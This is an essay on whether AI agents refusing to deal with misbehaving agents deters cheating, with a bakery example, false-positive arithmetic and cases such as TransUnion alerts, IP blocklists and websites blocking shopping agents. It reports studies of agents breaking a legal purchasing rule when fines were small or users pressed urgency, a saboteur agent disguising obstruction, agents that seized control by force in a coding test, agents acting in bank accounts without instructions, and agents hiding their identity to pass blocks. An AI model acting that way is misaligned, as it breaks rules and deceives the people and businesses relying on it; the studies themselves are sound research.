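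If the bakery wants its refusal to affect the supplier, it should therefore give the reason. "We won't buy from you because your laboratory certificate was forged" gives the supplier's agent or owner something to correct. If orders stop without explanation, the agent may conclude that its prices are too high.

### Knowing whom to distrust

Buyers' agents have trouble using reputation too. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated over projects with five issues each, such as budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly tried to make every negotiation fail, disguising its obstruction as hard bargaining. The same agents played 20 games. After each game, they scored how much they trusted the others and carried only those scores into the next.

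By the fifth game in the main setting, between 82.5% and 100% of the honest agents' assessments rated the saboteur below everyone else. Yet when honest agents received the scores without advice on how to use them, they did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents with no scores. In some failed negotiations, an honest agent voted against a deal because it expected the saboteur to reject the deal anyway, although the other four agents could have passed it without the saboteur's vote.

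Explicit guidance on using trust scores helped Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the two main models, a lot. In games with only one hard bargainer among the honest agents, it reached agreement 68.5% of the time with guidance and trust scores, compared with 45.5% with neither. To test whether the guidance alone was responsible, Sarker and colleagues also gave it to agents with random scores or with identical scores for everyone. Neither produced a significant improvement. The other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was better at judging whom to trust but gained less from the guidance.

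This experiment couldn't show whether distrust changes an offender's behaviour, because the saboteur had fixed instructions to prevent agreement. It does show that an accurate blacklist is not enough on its own. If the bakery's agent sees a poor rating for the supplier, it still has to work out whether to refuse, ask for a test or demand a bond. It should also be able to discount what a known saboteur does without giving up on deals with everyone else.

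### Whether agents will refuse when it is expensive

Even an agent with clear instructions may abandon a refusal if a better price is available. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. An employee asked each one where to buy toner cartridges. Three suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100 but had no environmental certificate. Two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800, delivered later and offered lower quality. The assistant's instructions stressed low cost, but the strictest version also said that state law required a certified supplier.

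Following the law therefore meant refusing the cheapest supplier and paying at least $2,400 more. With no mention of penalties, ten of the twelve models did so every time. The models were then told that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Since the fine was no more than the extra cost and would probably never be imposed, a company that cared only about money would break the rule. Five models complied as often as before, and five others complied less often, by at most 21 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B fell from 100% to 48%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 100% to 34%. Gemini returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

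When Israeli daycare centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. Charging members $50 for buying from a blacklisted supplier might have the same effect on some agents. A plain instruction not to buy could work better than a small penalty.

News about enforcement also made a large difference. In another version, the instructions mentioned the law, the unlikely audit and the small fine, but did not say that the law was compulsory. Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier only 8% of the time. With news that a similar company had been caught and fined, this rose to 92%, and Gemini's rate rose from 12% to 80%. News that another company had escaped an audit had the opposite effect. Publicising a few real refusals might therefore influence other agents more than publishing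 a rule.

The assistant responded strongly to the threat of a fine, whereas losing sales had almost no effect on the sellers in the marketplace experiment. The difference is probably in how much the agents had to work out for themselves. Okamoto and colleagues told the assistant about the fine and the chance of an audit just before it decided. The sellers had to infer from a falling rating that a claim they had made earlier was driving customers away.

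Pressure from the user undid most refusals. With the weaker wording and small fine, every model chose a certified supplier at most 9% of the time when the employee said the purchase was urgent. Adding an instruction to obey all laws whatever the user requested brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%, but no other model got above 45%. Many models also dropped the rule when a manager gave general permission to choose any supplier.

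An agent that ignores the law because an order is urgent has plainly failed. But the bakery's owner is entitled to call off a punitive refusal, so if she tells her agent that she needs flour by tomorrow, it might reasonably take that as permission to buy from the blacklisted supplier. Either way, more buyers will leave the boycott when supplies are short, which is also when the supplier can charge the most. Each test involved one simulated purchase, repeated 25 times, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other goods. Still, a boycott that needs 94% of buyers to refuse leaves very little room for such exceptions.

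### Where refusal could work between agents

Refusal has worked best when the offender could easily do what was asked, had much to lose and few other partners, and couldn't escape its record. Reform also required a way back. The experiments with AI agents add that the offender must be able to tell why others are refusing it, and that the agents doing the refusing need clear instructions. How many of these conditions an agent market meets depends heavily on how it is organised. The table compares a platform that checks who owns each agent with agents that pay each other directly:

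| Condition | Platform that verifies owners | Direct payments between agents |
|---|---|---|
| The offender can't return under a new name | Largely met, unless the owner sets up new companies | Not met, because a new wallet takes minutes to set up |
| Most possible partners refuse | Met if the platform suspends the offender | Unlikely, because each buyer decides alone |
| The offender has few other places to sell | Met only if the platform dominates its market | Rarely met |
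| The offender learns the reason and can return | The platform can notify the owner and set terms | Possible only if the agents or owners can be reached |
| Those refusing don't give in to a good price | The platform blocks the sale itself | Depends on each agent's model, instructions and user |

Direct payments do not meet most of these conditions today, so a buyer that refuses a bad agent may well protect itself but has little reason to expect the agent to improve. The registration and default settings described earlier could help meet the first two conditions.

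A large platform could meet most of the conditions, but only because it does the refusing itself. Individual punitive refusals would matter mainly where a platform won't act, or where enough buyers threaten to leave unless it does. The effect of a refusal also depends on why the supplier forged the certificate. If its flour is sound and it was saving time, it can get a real certificate and return. But if the flour would fail the test, the supplier would have to give up the sale to obey the rule, so it has much more reason to look for a buyer who doesn't check.

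## How often honest agents would be refused by mistake

The bakery's detector sometimes flags suppliers that never forged anything, and these suppliers have nothing to correct. With the figures in the bakery example, the detector flags more honest agents than cheats.

### What a single flag tells a buyer

If 2% of 1,000 suppliers' agents cheat, there are 20 cheats, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the 980 honest agents, which is 49. If the bakery refuses all 67 flagged agents, about 73% of the agents it refuses are honest.

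Most of the flags are wrong because cheats are rare. A small error rate among 980 honest agents produces more flags than a high detection rate among 20 cheats. The table shows how much the result depends on the share of agents that cheat and on the false positive rate, with detection fixed at 90%:

| Share of agents that cheat | False positive rate | Chance that a flagged agent is a cheat |
|---|---|---|
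| 0.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 2% | 1% | 65% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 95% |

Refusing can still be right for the bakery. Turning away an honest supplier costs it $50, the difference between a $200 deal and the $150 alternative. Buying from a cheat costs it $1,150, because it loses $1,000 and misses the $150 it could have had elsewhere. Refusing all 67 flagged suppliers therefore costs $2,450 and saves $20,700. The bakery could turn away 23 honest suppliers for every cheat and still break even. Turning away honest suppliers costs it an average of only $2.45 per supplier checked, so it has little reason of its own to pay for a better detector, even though the honest suppliers would want one.

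These odds justify refusing a supplier for protection, but refusing one as punishment is hard to defend, because nearly three times out of four the supplier would be punished for something it didn't do.

A good record should protect an honest supplier from one mistaken flag. If a cheat spoils one delivery in ten, 22 good deliveries in a row reduce the chance that a supplier is a cheat from 2% to about 0.2%. A flag raises that only to 3.5%, which is below the bakery's 4.2% threshold, so the bakery should keep buying. New suppliers have no such record, so wrongful refusals fall mostly on them.

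A larger share of flags would also be wrong if refusal deterred cheating. If a blacklist deterred nine cheats out of ten, only 0.2% of agents would still cheat, and 96.5% of flags on agents without a record would be wrong. Each buyer would then do better to ignore the flags, but if all buyers ignored them, cheating would be worthwhile again.

### How mistakes weaken deterrence

Wrongful refusals also give suppliers less reason to be honest. Suppose that every buyer permanently refuses any supplier with a flag, and that the detector wrongly flags an honest supplier with probability *ε* each month. The supplier earns *v* this month and is still trading next month with probability 1 − *ε*. The value today of all its honest trade is then

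*V* = *v* / (1 − *δ*(1 − *ε*))

If it cheats once, it gains *g*, but its chance of still trading next month falls from 1 − *ε* to 1 − *d*. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

*g* ≤ *δ*(*d* − *ε*)*V*

With no false positives, *V* is $1,000 and the right-hand side is $855, which is enough to deter a forgery worth $800. With a false positive rate of 5% a month, *V* falls to $513 and the right-hand side falls to about $414, roughly half the $800 needed to deter the forgery.

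Most of that drop comes from the fall in *V*. The detector would wrongly flag an honest supplier after about 20 months on average, and it would flag 46% of honest suppliers within a year. If a supplier will probably lose its customers soon anyway, it gives up less by cheating them now. Deterrence holds in this example only if the detector wrongly flags fewer than about one honest supplier in 300 each month.

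The calculation treats each month's errors as independent. A detector might instead keep flagging the same 5% of suppliers, perhaps because their paperwork is unusual. The other 95% would then have as much to lose as before, while the flagged suppliers would have no reason to be honest.

Buyers could refuse a supplier only when a second detector agrees with the first. If the detectors err independently, both flag an honest supplier only 0.25% of the time, so about 87% of refusals would be correct. But they both catch a cheat only 81% of the time, so the expected loss from cheating is about $732, just short of the $800 gain. The bakery example leaves so little margin that any rule strict enough to protect most honest suppliers also lets too many cheats through.

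The second detector also helps much less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If it repeats half of the first one's false positives, only about 40% of refusals are correct. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share mistakes. When Anthropic had 30 copies of a model start work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Two bakeries whose agents run on the same model may therefore not give independent opinions of a supplier.

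### Shared lists and mistaken identity

Suppose an honest supplier sells to a hundred bakeries, and each bakery acts only on its own detector, which has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging the supplier each month. The supplier loses about five customers a month by mistake. If the bakeries share one detector, the average loss is still five, but the supplier now has a 5% chance each month of losing all hundred at once, which is usually harder for a business to survive than losing a few.

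A list is worse still if any member can add a supplier that its own detector has flagged. With a hundred independent detectors, at least one will flag an honest supplier in 99.4% of months, and at least two will do so in 96%. These figures don't include suppliers that a rival adds on purpose. A list that requires a second flag therefore has to specify whose flag counts, or require a fixed share of members to agree.

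A shared list that relies on a crude detector can flag many innocent people, as one US court case shows. In 2002, the credit reporting agency TransUnion began selling businesses an extra check on their customers. Its software compared only a customer's first and last name with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and it flagged anyone who shared a name with someone on the list as a "potential match". The US Supreme Court noted in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the list.

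Sergio Ramirez was one of them. In 2011, he and his wife had chosen a car and agreed on a price when the dealership ran a credit check. A salesman told him the dealership wouldn't sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy it in her own name. The dealership had the same lopsided incentives as the bakery. It is generally illegal to do business with anyone on the Treasury's list, so selling to the wrong person could be very costly, while turning away an innocent one meant losing at most a sale.

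Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. Over seven months, TransUnion had sent businesses reports on 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court decided that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the inaccurate alerts, and compared an alert that nobody outside the company had seen to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. On that view, the harm begins when others receive the flag, and a hundred bakeries might then act on it.

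AI agents may be easier to mistake for one another than people are. Two suppliers can use the same model, so a detector that identifies a forger by its writing style might also flag an honest agent built on that model. Matching agents by wallet or model name has similar problems.

### When agents judge each other's refusals

So far, a mistake has harmed only the flagged supplier and the buyers that turned it away. The harm can spread if agents also judge each other by whom they deal with, as secondary refusal requires. Researchers who study cooperation call the general process indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with good reputations and earn good reputations by doing so.

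The standard model is a game in which one player, the donor, can give up a small benefit to give another player a larger one. Helping in this way corresponds to making a deal in a market. Onlookers then label the donor good or bad. Under most of the rules that researchers study, helping a good player is good and refusing one is bad. The rules differ on how to judge a donor who meets a bad player.

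Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, simulated five of these rules. In one version, everyone shared a single public verdict on each player. In the other, players formed their own opinions from what they happened to see. Players sometimes misread an action or failed to carry out the one they intended, each with a 3% probability. The last two columns show how often players who never cooperate made up less than half of the population after 100 generations:

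| Rule | Dealing with a bad agent is | Refusing a bad agent is | Public verdicts | Private verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 75% | 72% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 100% | 77% |
| Staying | Neutral | Neutral | 100% | 97% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 100% | 9% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 100% | 35% |

Under stern judging, the bakery gains standing by refusing a blacklisted supplier and loses it by buying, which is what a boycott's organisers would want. Under shunning, the bakery loses standing either way, so bad reputations spread to agents that merely meet a bad one. Even with public verdicts, players who followed the shunning rule cooperated only about 56% of the time, compared with 94% under stern judging.

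Stern judging fails when agents judge each other privately, because a justified refusal looks unjustified to anyone who disagrees about the target. Suppose firm A wrongly believes a supplier is a cheat and refuses to deal with it. Firm B thinks the supplier is honest, so it labels A bad and stops dealing with A. Firm C still trusts A, so it labels B bad, and one error about a supplier has now damaged the reputations of two honest firms.

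In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) simulated 90 players. A third followed one of eight rules that work well with public verdicts, and the rest either always cooperated or never did. When observers misread 5% of actions, the players who followed the rule judged each other bad 11.6% of the time, because early disagreements led to further ones. The outcome is even worse under stern judging with private verdicts, where *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* reports that everyone ends up with a good reputation in the eyes of half the population, whether they cooperate or not. Reputation then doesn't reflect conduct, and all the players stop cooperating.

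These models describe how behaviour evolves in a population, and their players are much simpler than people or AI agents. Schmid and colleagues also point out that completely private opinions are an extreme case, because gossip settles some disagreements. The models still give a reason to be wary of secondary refusal, because without one shared and reasonably accurate list, agents that penalise others for their choice of partners will penalise many honest agents.

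Some AI models already lean towards the strict rules. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a total of 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another, and asked whether the first person deserved a good reputation. Nearly all the models agreed about how to treat people with good reputations. When the other person had a bad reputation, most models approved of helping but disagreed about refusing, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and two smaller models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, leaned towards shunning.

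Pires and colleagues then simulated populations that used these verdicts. With public reputations, rules near stern judging produced cooperation about 96% of the time, compared with 75% for simple standing and 24% for shunning. Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced the most cooperation of any model's rule when reputations were public, but almost none when reputations were private. Nearly all the models also judged people differently depending on the gender or cultural background their names suggested, and the situation described affected the judgments even more. Two agents could therefore get different reputations for the same conduct.

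Instructions can make a model's judgements stricter. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) studied games with several players, in which models usually approved of helping people with bad reputations. When their instructions included background on payoffs and reputations or on the purpose of social norms, the models approved of such help less and became more willing to endorse refusal as punishment. A developer who wants agents to support a boycott might use similar instructions. If each agent keeps its own opinions of others, these instructions could make a tolerant rule too strict to cope with errors.

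### How well AI agents can tell who is honest

In Anthropic's coding experiment, agents that had mistaken each other for saboteurs nearly always reached a truce if they ran on Mythos 5, but usually did not if they ran on the older Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. But in some runs with the more capable Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, and the agents reached a truce only after the winner reversed what it had done.

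In many of the truces, the agents left notes saying what their instructions were, apologised and asked for a human to step in. An agent on a blacklist may have no way to send such a note to the agents refusing it. If the bakery's agent stops replying to a flagged supplier, it will never learn that the certificate number was mistyped.

Agents also need to know whose reports to believe. In Anthropic's test with a lying scout, newer models generally came closer than older ones to an ideal listener that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Anthropic scored the models' decisions, so the results don't show how often the models distrusted an honest scout.

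Another of Anthropic's tests is closer to the situation of an honest agent under suspicion. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as which of two properties to buy. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the right answer depended on facts that were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Agents either kept their own evidence to themselves or didn't press it against the apparent consensus. A supplier with proof that it was wrongly flagged would have to overcome the same tendency.

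Anthropic's researchers point out that simply making agents more sceptical or more trusting won't solve both problems. A more sceptical agent resists liars better, but it also dismisses more honest dissenters.

Track records could help agents decide which other agents to distrust, but some models barely use them. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models five rounds of history in which one adviser was always right and another always wrong. They trained the models to answer mathematics and programming questions using the advice, then swapped the advisers' behaviour. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse after the swap, but accuracy changed by at most 11 percentage points and sometimes rose, because the models had mostly judged the advice in front of them. Models did much better when they assessed each adviser before seeing the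 new question. On the programming questions, one untrained model went from 50% to 76% correct when the advisers gave only their answers. A buyer's agent could likewise review a supplier's past deliveries before it looks at the flag.

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) has the best reported result for excluding bad agents. Its system, A-Trust, examines which parts of a message a language model attends to and looks for patterns that tend to accompany false, illogical, irrelevant or otherwise untrustworthy messages. It removes an agent after flagging more than 80% of that agent's messages over the last 20 tasks. It removed every attacker, and it removed no agents when there were no attackers.

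Mistakes were more common for individual messages. In runs without attackers, the system flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of messages, even on tasks that the group got right. The 80% threshold kept honest agents from being refused. If errors are independent and each task involves one message, an agent with a 10% chance of a false flag on each message has less than one chance in a trillion of getting 17 or more flags out of 20. Filtering out harmless messages still raised the groups' error rates in runs without attackers by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

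This task was much easier than policing a market. Most of the groups had four agents, and no agent could leave and return under a new name. The attackers also misbehaved persistently. A supplier that forges one certificate in twenty would never come near the 80% threshold, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many honest suppliers. He and colleagues counted wrongful removals only in runs without attackers, so the result doesn't show how often honest agents would be wrongly removed when an attacker is trying to make them look guilty.

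### What it costs to reduce mistakes

A market can reduce the harm to honest suppliers by making penalties shorter, milder or easier to reverse, but each of these changes also makes cheating less risky. The table uses the same figures as before, including a 5% monthly false positive rate for a single detector:

| What happens after a flag | Value of an honest supplier's trade | Expected loss from cheating once |
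|---|---|---|
| Permanent refusal | $513 | $414 |
| Permanent refusal only if two independent detectors agree | $955 | $732 |
| Refusal for one year | $696 | $258 |
| A warning the first time, permanent refusal the second | $763 | $202, or $414 after a warning |
| Permanent refusal unless a review clears the supplier | $913 | $776 |

None of these would deter an $800 forgery, though all of them would deter cheating that gains $200 or less. A market can therefore be lenient about small offences but may need something besides refusal for large ones. Bonds are one option, but they also penalise honest agents by mistake. If an inspector wrongly fails 5% of good flour, an honest supplier with a $900 bond would lose an average of $45 a sale, almost all of its $50 profit.

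Letting refusals expire takes little effort because nobody has to examine anything. A wrongly flagged supplier would get its customers back after a year, but at these error rates it would trade for about 20 months before being wrongly flagged again and losing them for another 12. A shorter ban would do the supplier less harm but would be an even weaker deterrent.

Graduated penalties give a warning for a first flag and harsher penalties for repeated flags. An honest supplier is unlikely to be flagged twice in quick succession, while an active cheat probably will be. However, every supplier can cheat once with little punishment, and one that can change its identity can do this again under each new name. Warnings therefore suit markets that verify who owns each agent. A warning can also carry a mild penalty, such as a compulsory test of the next delivery.

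An appeal does the most for honest suppliers if the reviewer is accurate. The figures in the table assume a review that clears 90% of honest suppliers and no cheats. If it also cleared half of the cheats, a supplier's expected loss from cheating would fall to $386. If reviews cost $100 each, an honest supplier that paid for its own would spend about $5 a month, which it could afford from a $50 profit but a seller of ten-cent services could not.

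People can't appeal a flag they don't know about. US law requires credit reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy" and to show people everything in their files on request. When Ramirez asked for his file the day after the dealership turned him away, TransUnion sent him a copy that didn't mention the alert. It told him about the alert in a separate letter and eventually removed the alert. Whoever runs a blacklist for AI agents would need to tell a supplier's owner what the accusation is, what evidence supports it and who can withdraw it.

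Graded scores are another way to keep one mistake from ruining a reputation. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with a score that rose or fell by one point after each observed action. Players refused only those who scored below a threshold. Even though verdicts were private and observers misread 10% of actions, four of the eight leading rules kept cooperation well above 75%. But a supplier with a high score can cheat several times before anyone refuses it, and it may need only one large forgery to get what it wants.

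A central institution can prevent disagreements from spreading by publishing one verdict for everyone. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* finds that, with the right size and strictness, such an institution can support at least as much cooperation as stern judging does, whichever rule people use. This assumes that everyone accepts its verdicts. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out exactly which rules stay stable despite errors, including when verdicts are public. But when the institution makes a mistake, every buyer makes it too, so the institution needs a good appeals process more than a single bakery does.

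Forgiveness can worsen honest agents' opinions of each other if each agent forgives privately. In Schmid and colleagues' 2021 simulations, players privately upgraded 5% of the bad verdicts they would otherwise have reached. Players who followed the rule then judged each other bad 12.5% of the time, up from 11.6%, and misjudged 13.9% of persistent defectors as good, up from 7.5%. A player who had privately forgiven a defector went on to condemn others for refusing it. Openly cooperating with someone despite a bad reputation caused less confusion, because others could see it, and bad verdicts fell to 10.9%. Even so, it helped cooperation evolve under only one of the eight rules. If the bakery decides that its supplier deserves another chance, it should ask for the entry on the shared list to be changed before it buys, because other buyers can't tell a private exception from a willingness to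 deal with cheats.

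## Who bears the cost of a refusal

When one AI agent refuses to deal with another, the people who run or use either agent can lose wages or savings, and so can people who had no part in the deal. The refused agent has no wages or savings of its own to lose.

### Losses in the bakery example

When the bakery's agent turns away a supplier that would have delivered sound flour, the bakery's owner and the supplier's owner each lose $50 a month. If the supplier's owner ordered the forgery, she deserves her loss. If her agent defied her or an outsider hijacked it, she is losing money over something she may not know about. Still, she chose the agent, profits from its sales and can replace it. These are good reasons to hold her responsible once she knows about the forgery, but weak reasons to make her pay before anyone has told her.

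Third parties can lose more from a refusal than either agent's owner. Suppose a flour supplier charges each bakery $500 a month, keeps $50, and spends the rest on grain, wages and transport. If a hundred bakeries drop the supplier, its owner loses $5,000 a month, while the farmers, millers and drivers she pays lose up to $45,000. The bakeries still need flour, so most of that money goes to another supplier's workers. That makes the overall loss much smaller, but it doesn't compensate a driver who loses his job.

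If no other supplier can deliver, the bakery loses the full $200 and its customers may go without bread.

### Choosing a target

How many people a refusal hurts depends on what the bakery refuses to deal with. It could refuse one running copy of the agent, every agent built on the same model, every agent from the same deployer (the company that runs the agent as a service), or the owner the agent acts for.

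| Target | Who else loses | How an offender gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | Almost nobody | Starts another copy |
| The model | Everyone whose agent uses that model | Switches to another model |
| The deployer | All of the deployer's customers | Moves to another service |
| The owner | The owner's staff and customers | Trades under a new name, if nobody checks |

Suppose 1,000 suppliers use agents that run on the same model, and 20 of those agents cheat because their owners told them to. Blacklisting the model would shut out 980 honest suppliers, while the 20 dishonest owners could switch to another model the same day. But if an update had made every copy of the model willing to forge certificates to save a sale, blacklisting only the 20 copies already caught would leave 980 others willing to do the same. Buyers would then have good reason to refuse the model until its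 developer fixed it.

The target of a refusal should therefore depend on the cause of the misconduct. If the owner is dishonest, she should lose business whichever agent she uses. If an outsider has hijacked her agent, it is enough to refuse that copy until she has secured it. If the deployer could stop the misconduct but won't, the deployer is a reasonable target. But the bakery's agent often can't tell which of these has happened, and the deployer's name may be the easiest thing for it to recognise.

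### What happened with internet blocklists

Network operators have long faced a similar problem with blocklists of internet addresses used to send spam or attack other computers. Blocking an address can also block people who did neither, because an address often isn't tied to one person. Several households may share one, or a provider may give it to different customers on different days.

Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, measured how often innocent people are blocked because they share an internet address with someone else or are assigned one that was already blocked. They collected 151 public blocklists over 83 days. They found shared addresses by looking for several people using the file-sharing network BitTorrent from one address at the same time, and found addresses that changed hands by using logs from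 measurement devices that volunteers had plugged into their home networks.

About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and about 53% contained at least one that changed hands daily. In the worst cases, a block could have affected 78 people or lasted 44 days. Most cases were much milder. Only two users were detected for 68.5% of the shared addresses on the lists, and shared addresses and those that changed hands daily each made up just over 1% of the 2.2 million addresses listed. But these are minimum figures, because the method missed anyone who didn't use BitTorrent. Some blocks may also have lasted longer than 44 days, which was the full length of the longer observation period.

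Addresses that changed hands daily stayed on spam blacklists for three days on average. After the first day, the block probably affected a new customer, while the spammer had moved to another address. A blacklist of agents' wallets or rented accounts could likewise end up blocking their next users.

More recent evidence comes from Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, examines addresses that internet providers share among hundreds or thousands of customers. On average, 7% of the traffic from these addresses appeared to be automated, compared with 13.1% from other addresses. Cloudflare's customers nevertheless restricted the shared addresses three times as often, probably because each one sent the combined requests of so many people. Such sharing is most common in poorer regions, where providers have fewer addresses for each user.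 Similarly, if many people who can't afford their own agent use the same free one, they would all suffer when other agents refuse to deal with it because one person misused it.

In a survey by Ramanathan and colleagues, 59% of 65 network operators used blocklists to block traffic directly. The researchers recommend blocking when an attack could overwhelm a network, even if this also blocks innocent users. For spam, they suggest greylisting, in which a mail server temporarily rejects a message and accepts it if the sender tries again. The bakery's equivalent would be to ask a flagged supplier for a test instead of refusing it outright.

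### When websites turned agents away

In autumn 2026, many companies began blocking AI agents that customers had sent to shop, book or move money for them. The details below come from Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026), Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), and InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Engadget's reporting.

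| Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocked Muse, Meta's personal assistant, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it | Security, privacy and transparency |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked outside agents from customer accounts | Risk to clients and the bank |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked unauthorised agents | Control over authentication and the customer's experience |
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data licence | Its licensing terms |
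| eBay | Bans unauthorised buying agents in its rules | Control over automated access |
| Delta | Stopped agents from booking tickets, according to The Verge | It has no booking connection for outside agents, and did not confirm a deliberate block |
| Walmart | Its checks interrupted Muse | None, as it hadn't designed the checks to stop Muse |

Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners, but its ordinary anti-bot checks accidentally blocked Muse by requiring proof that it was human. Users also reported that their agents had stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, but they couldn't tell whether those blocks were deliberate.

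A bank that blocks an outside AI agent denies the customer a service they wanted, but admitting the agent can leave the customer to pay for its mistakes. Dunya News, citing Axios, reported that some agents seemed to be acting in customers' accounts without instructions. InternetUA reports that JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, objected to agents that log in with a customer's password and read the screen to move money. He warned that customers who share their passwords may be liable for what the agent does. So far, the blocks seem to affect few bank customers. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the number of blocks in his daily reports was small. Morgan Stanley had also blocked outside agents, although a source there said the firm had seen no rogue ones.

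Agent makers replied that the blocks hurt customers. Meta argued that a site that turns away a personal agent turns away the customer behind it (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents*). Perplexity, which Amazon is suing over its AI browser, says it acts with its users' permission. An appeals court lifted an injunction against Perplexity in August 2026, but the case continues. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the assistant Grok, suggested he might start a competitor to Amazon. Meta also made deals with retailers that would admit Muse, including Walmart, Gap and Best Buy. Meta is working with other companies on a common standard for authorised agents, according to 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026).

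Most of these companies blocked outside agents in general rather than particular agents for breaking rules, although Amazon did object to how Muse operates. The blocks are therefore weak evidence about whether refusing misaligned agents improves their conduct. They do show that a company that can't tell agents apart may quickly refuse a whole category, cutting off customers who may have done nothing wrong.

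Blocks on AI agents may also fall mainly on honest ones. *If you block an AI agent* (Ginzburg, 2026) reports a test in which agents visited more than 1,500 organisations and identified themselves, and about 26% of the organisations blocked them. An agent that hides what it is and logs in with its user's password can often get through. Ginzburg runs a company that sells AI agents, so he has an interest in persuading businesses to admit them. His company publishes its checks, but the test didn't measure how many businesses lost customers by blocking agents.

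He also describes how such losses can go unnoticed. A traveller's agent comes back with three flights, and nobody tells the traveller about a fourth that the agent couldn't book, so the airline gets no complaint.

A narrower block would avoid some of this harm. Cloudflare complains in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that websites see only the agent and not the user behind it. One remedy is a "Hashed User ID", a code that lets a site recognise one account behind a shared agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the site can then act against one abusive user without shutting out everyone else who uses that agent. Cloudflare sells these controls, and they have limits, since the site has to trust the code it receives and an abuser may be able to open another account. Even so, the code is a far better target for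 a block than the name of an assistant with millions of users.

### What sanctions do to bystanders

The largest body of evidence on harm to third parties is about sanctions between states. It applies to AI agents only by analogy, since a flour seller that loses a customer is harmed far less than a country that loses access to world trade.

*Effects of International Sanctions on Age-Specific Mortality* (Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It estimated that sanctions imposed without United Nations backing were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (95% confidence interval roughly 368,000 to 761,000), similar to estimates of the worldwide death toll from armed conflict. The effect was strongest among children under five.

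The main difficulty is that governments often impose sanctions on countries already at war or in economic collapse, where death rates might have risen anyway. The researchers used several statistical methods to separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of these crises, including comparing death rates before and after sanctions began and giving more weight to similar countries without sanctions. These methods can't fully rule out other causes, so the total is much less certain than the finding that broad economic sanctions can kill people who had no part in their government's decisions.

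An earlier case shows how badly such estimates can go wrong. A 1999 survey in Iraq suggested that child mortality had more than doubled under UN sanctions, and many people concluded that the sanctions had killed half a million children. Later surveys found no such rise. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq* (2017) that the Iraqi government had manipulated the figures. A government under sanctions has a reason to exaggerate the harm they cause, and the owner of a blacklisted supplier would have a similar reason.

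### When intermediaries refuse too much

Some of the harm from sanctions comes from over-compliance, where companies refuse more business than the law requires. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking US sanctions. A bank that earns small fees from a charity or money-transfer firm has little reason to run even a slight risk of a penalty like that. Checking each customer is also expensive, so the bank may drop all customers of that kind.

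In 2013, Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which many Somali families relied on for money from relatives abroad. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) found that about two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers. Some resorted to carrying cash, which is harder to trace.

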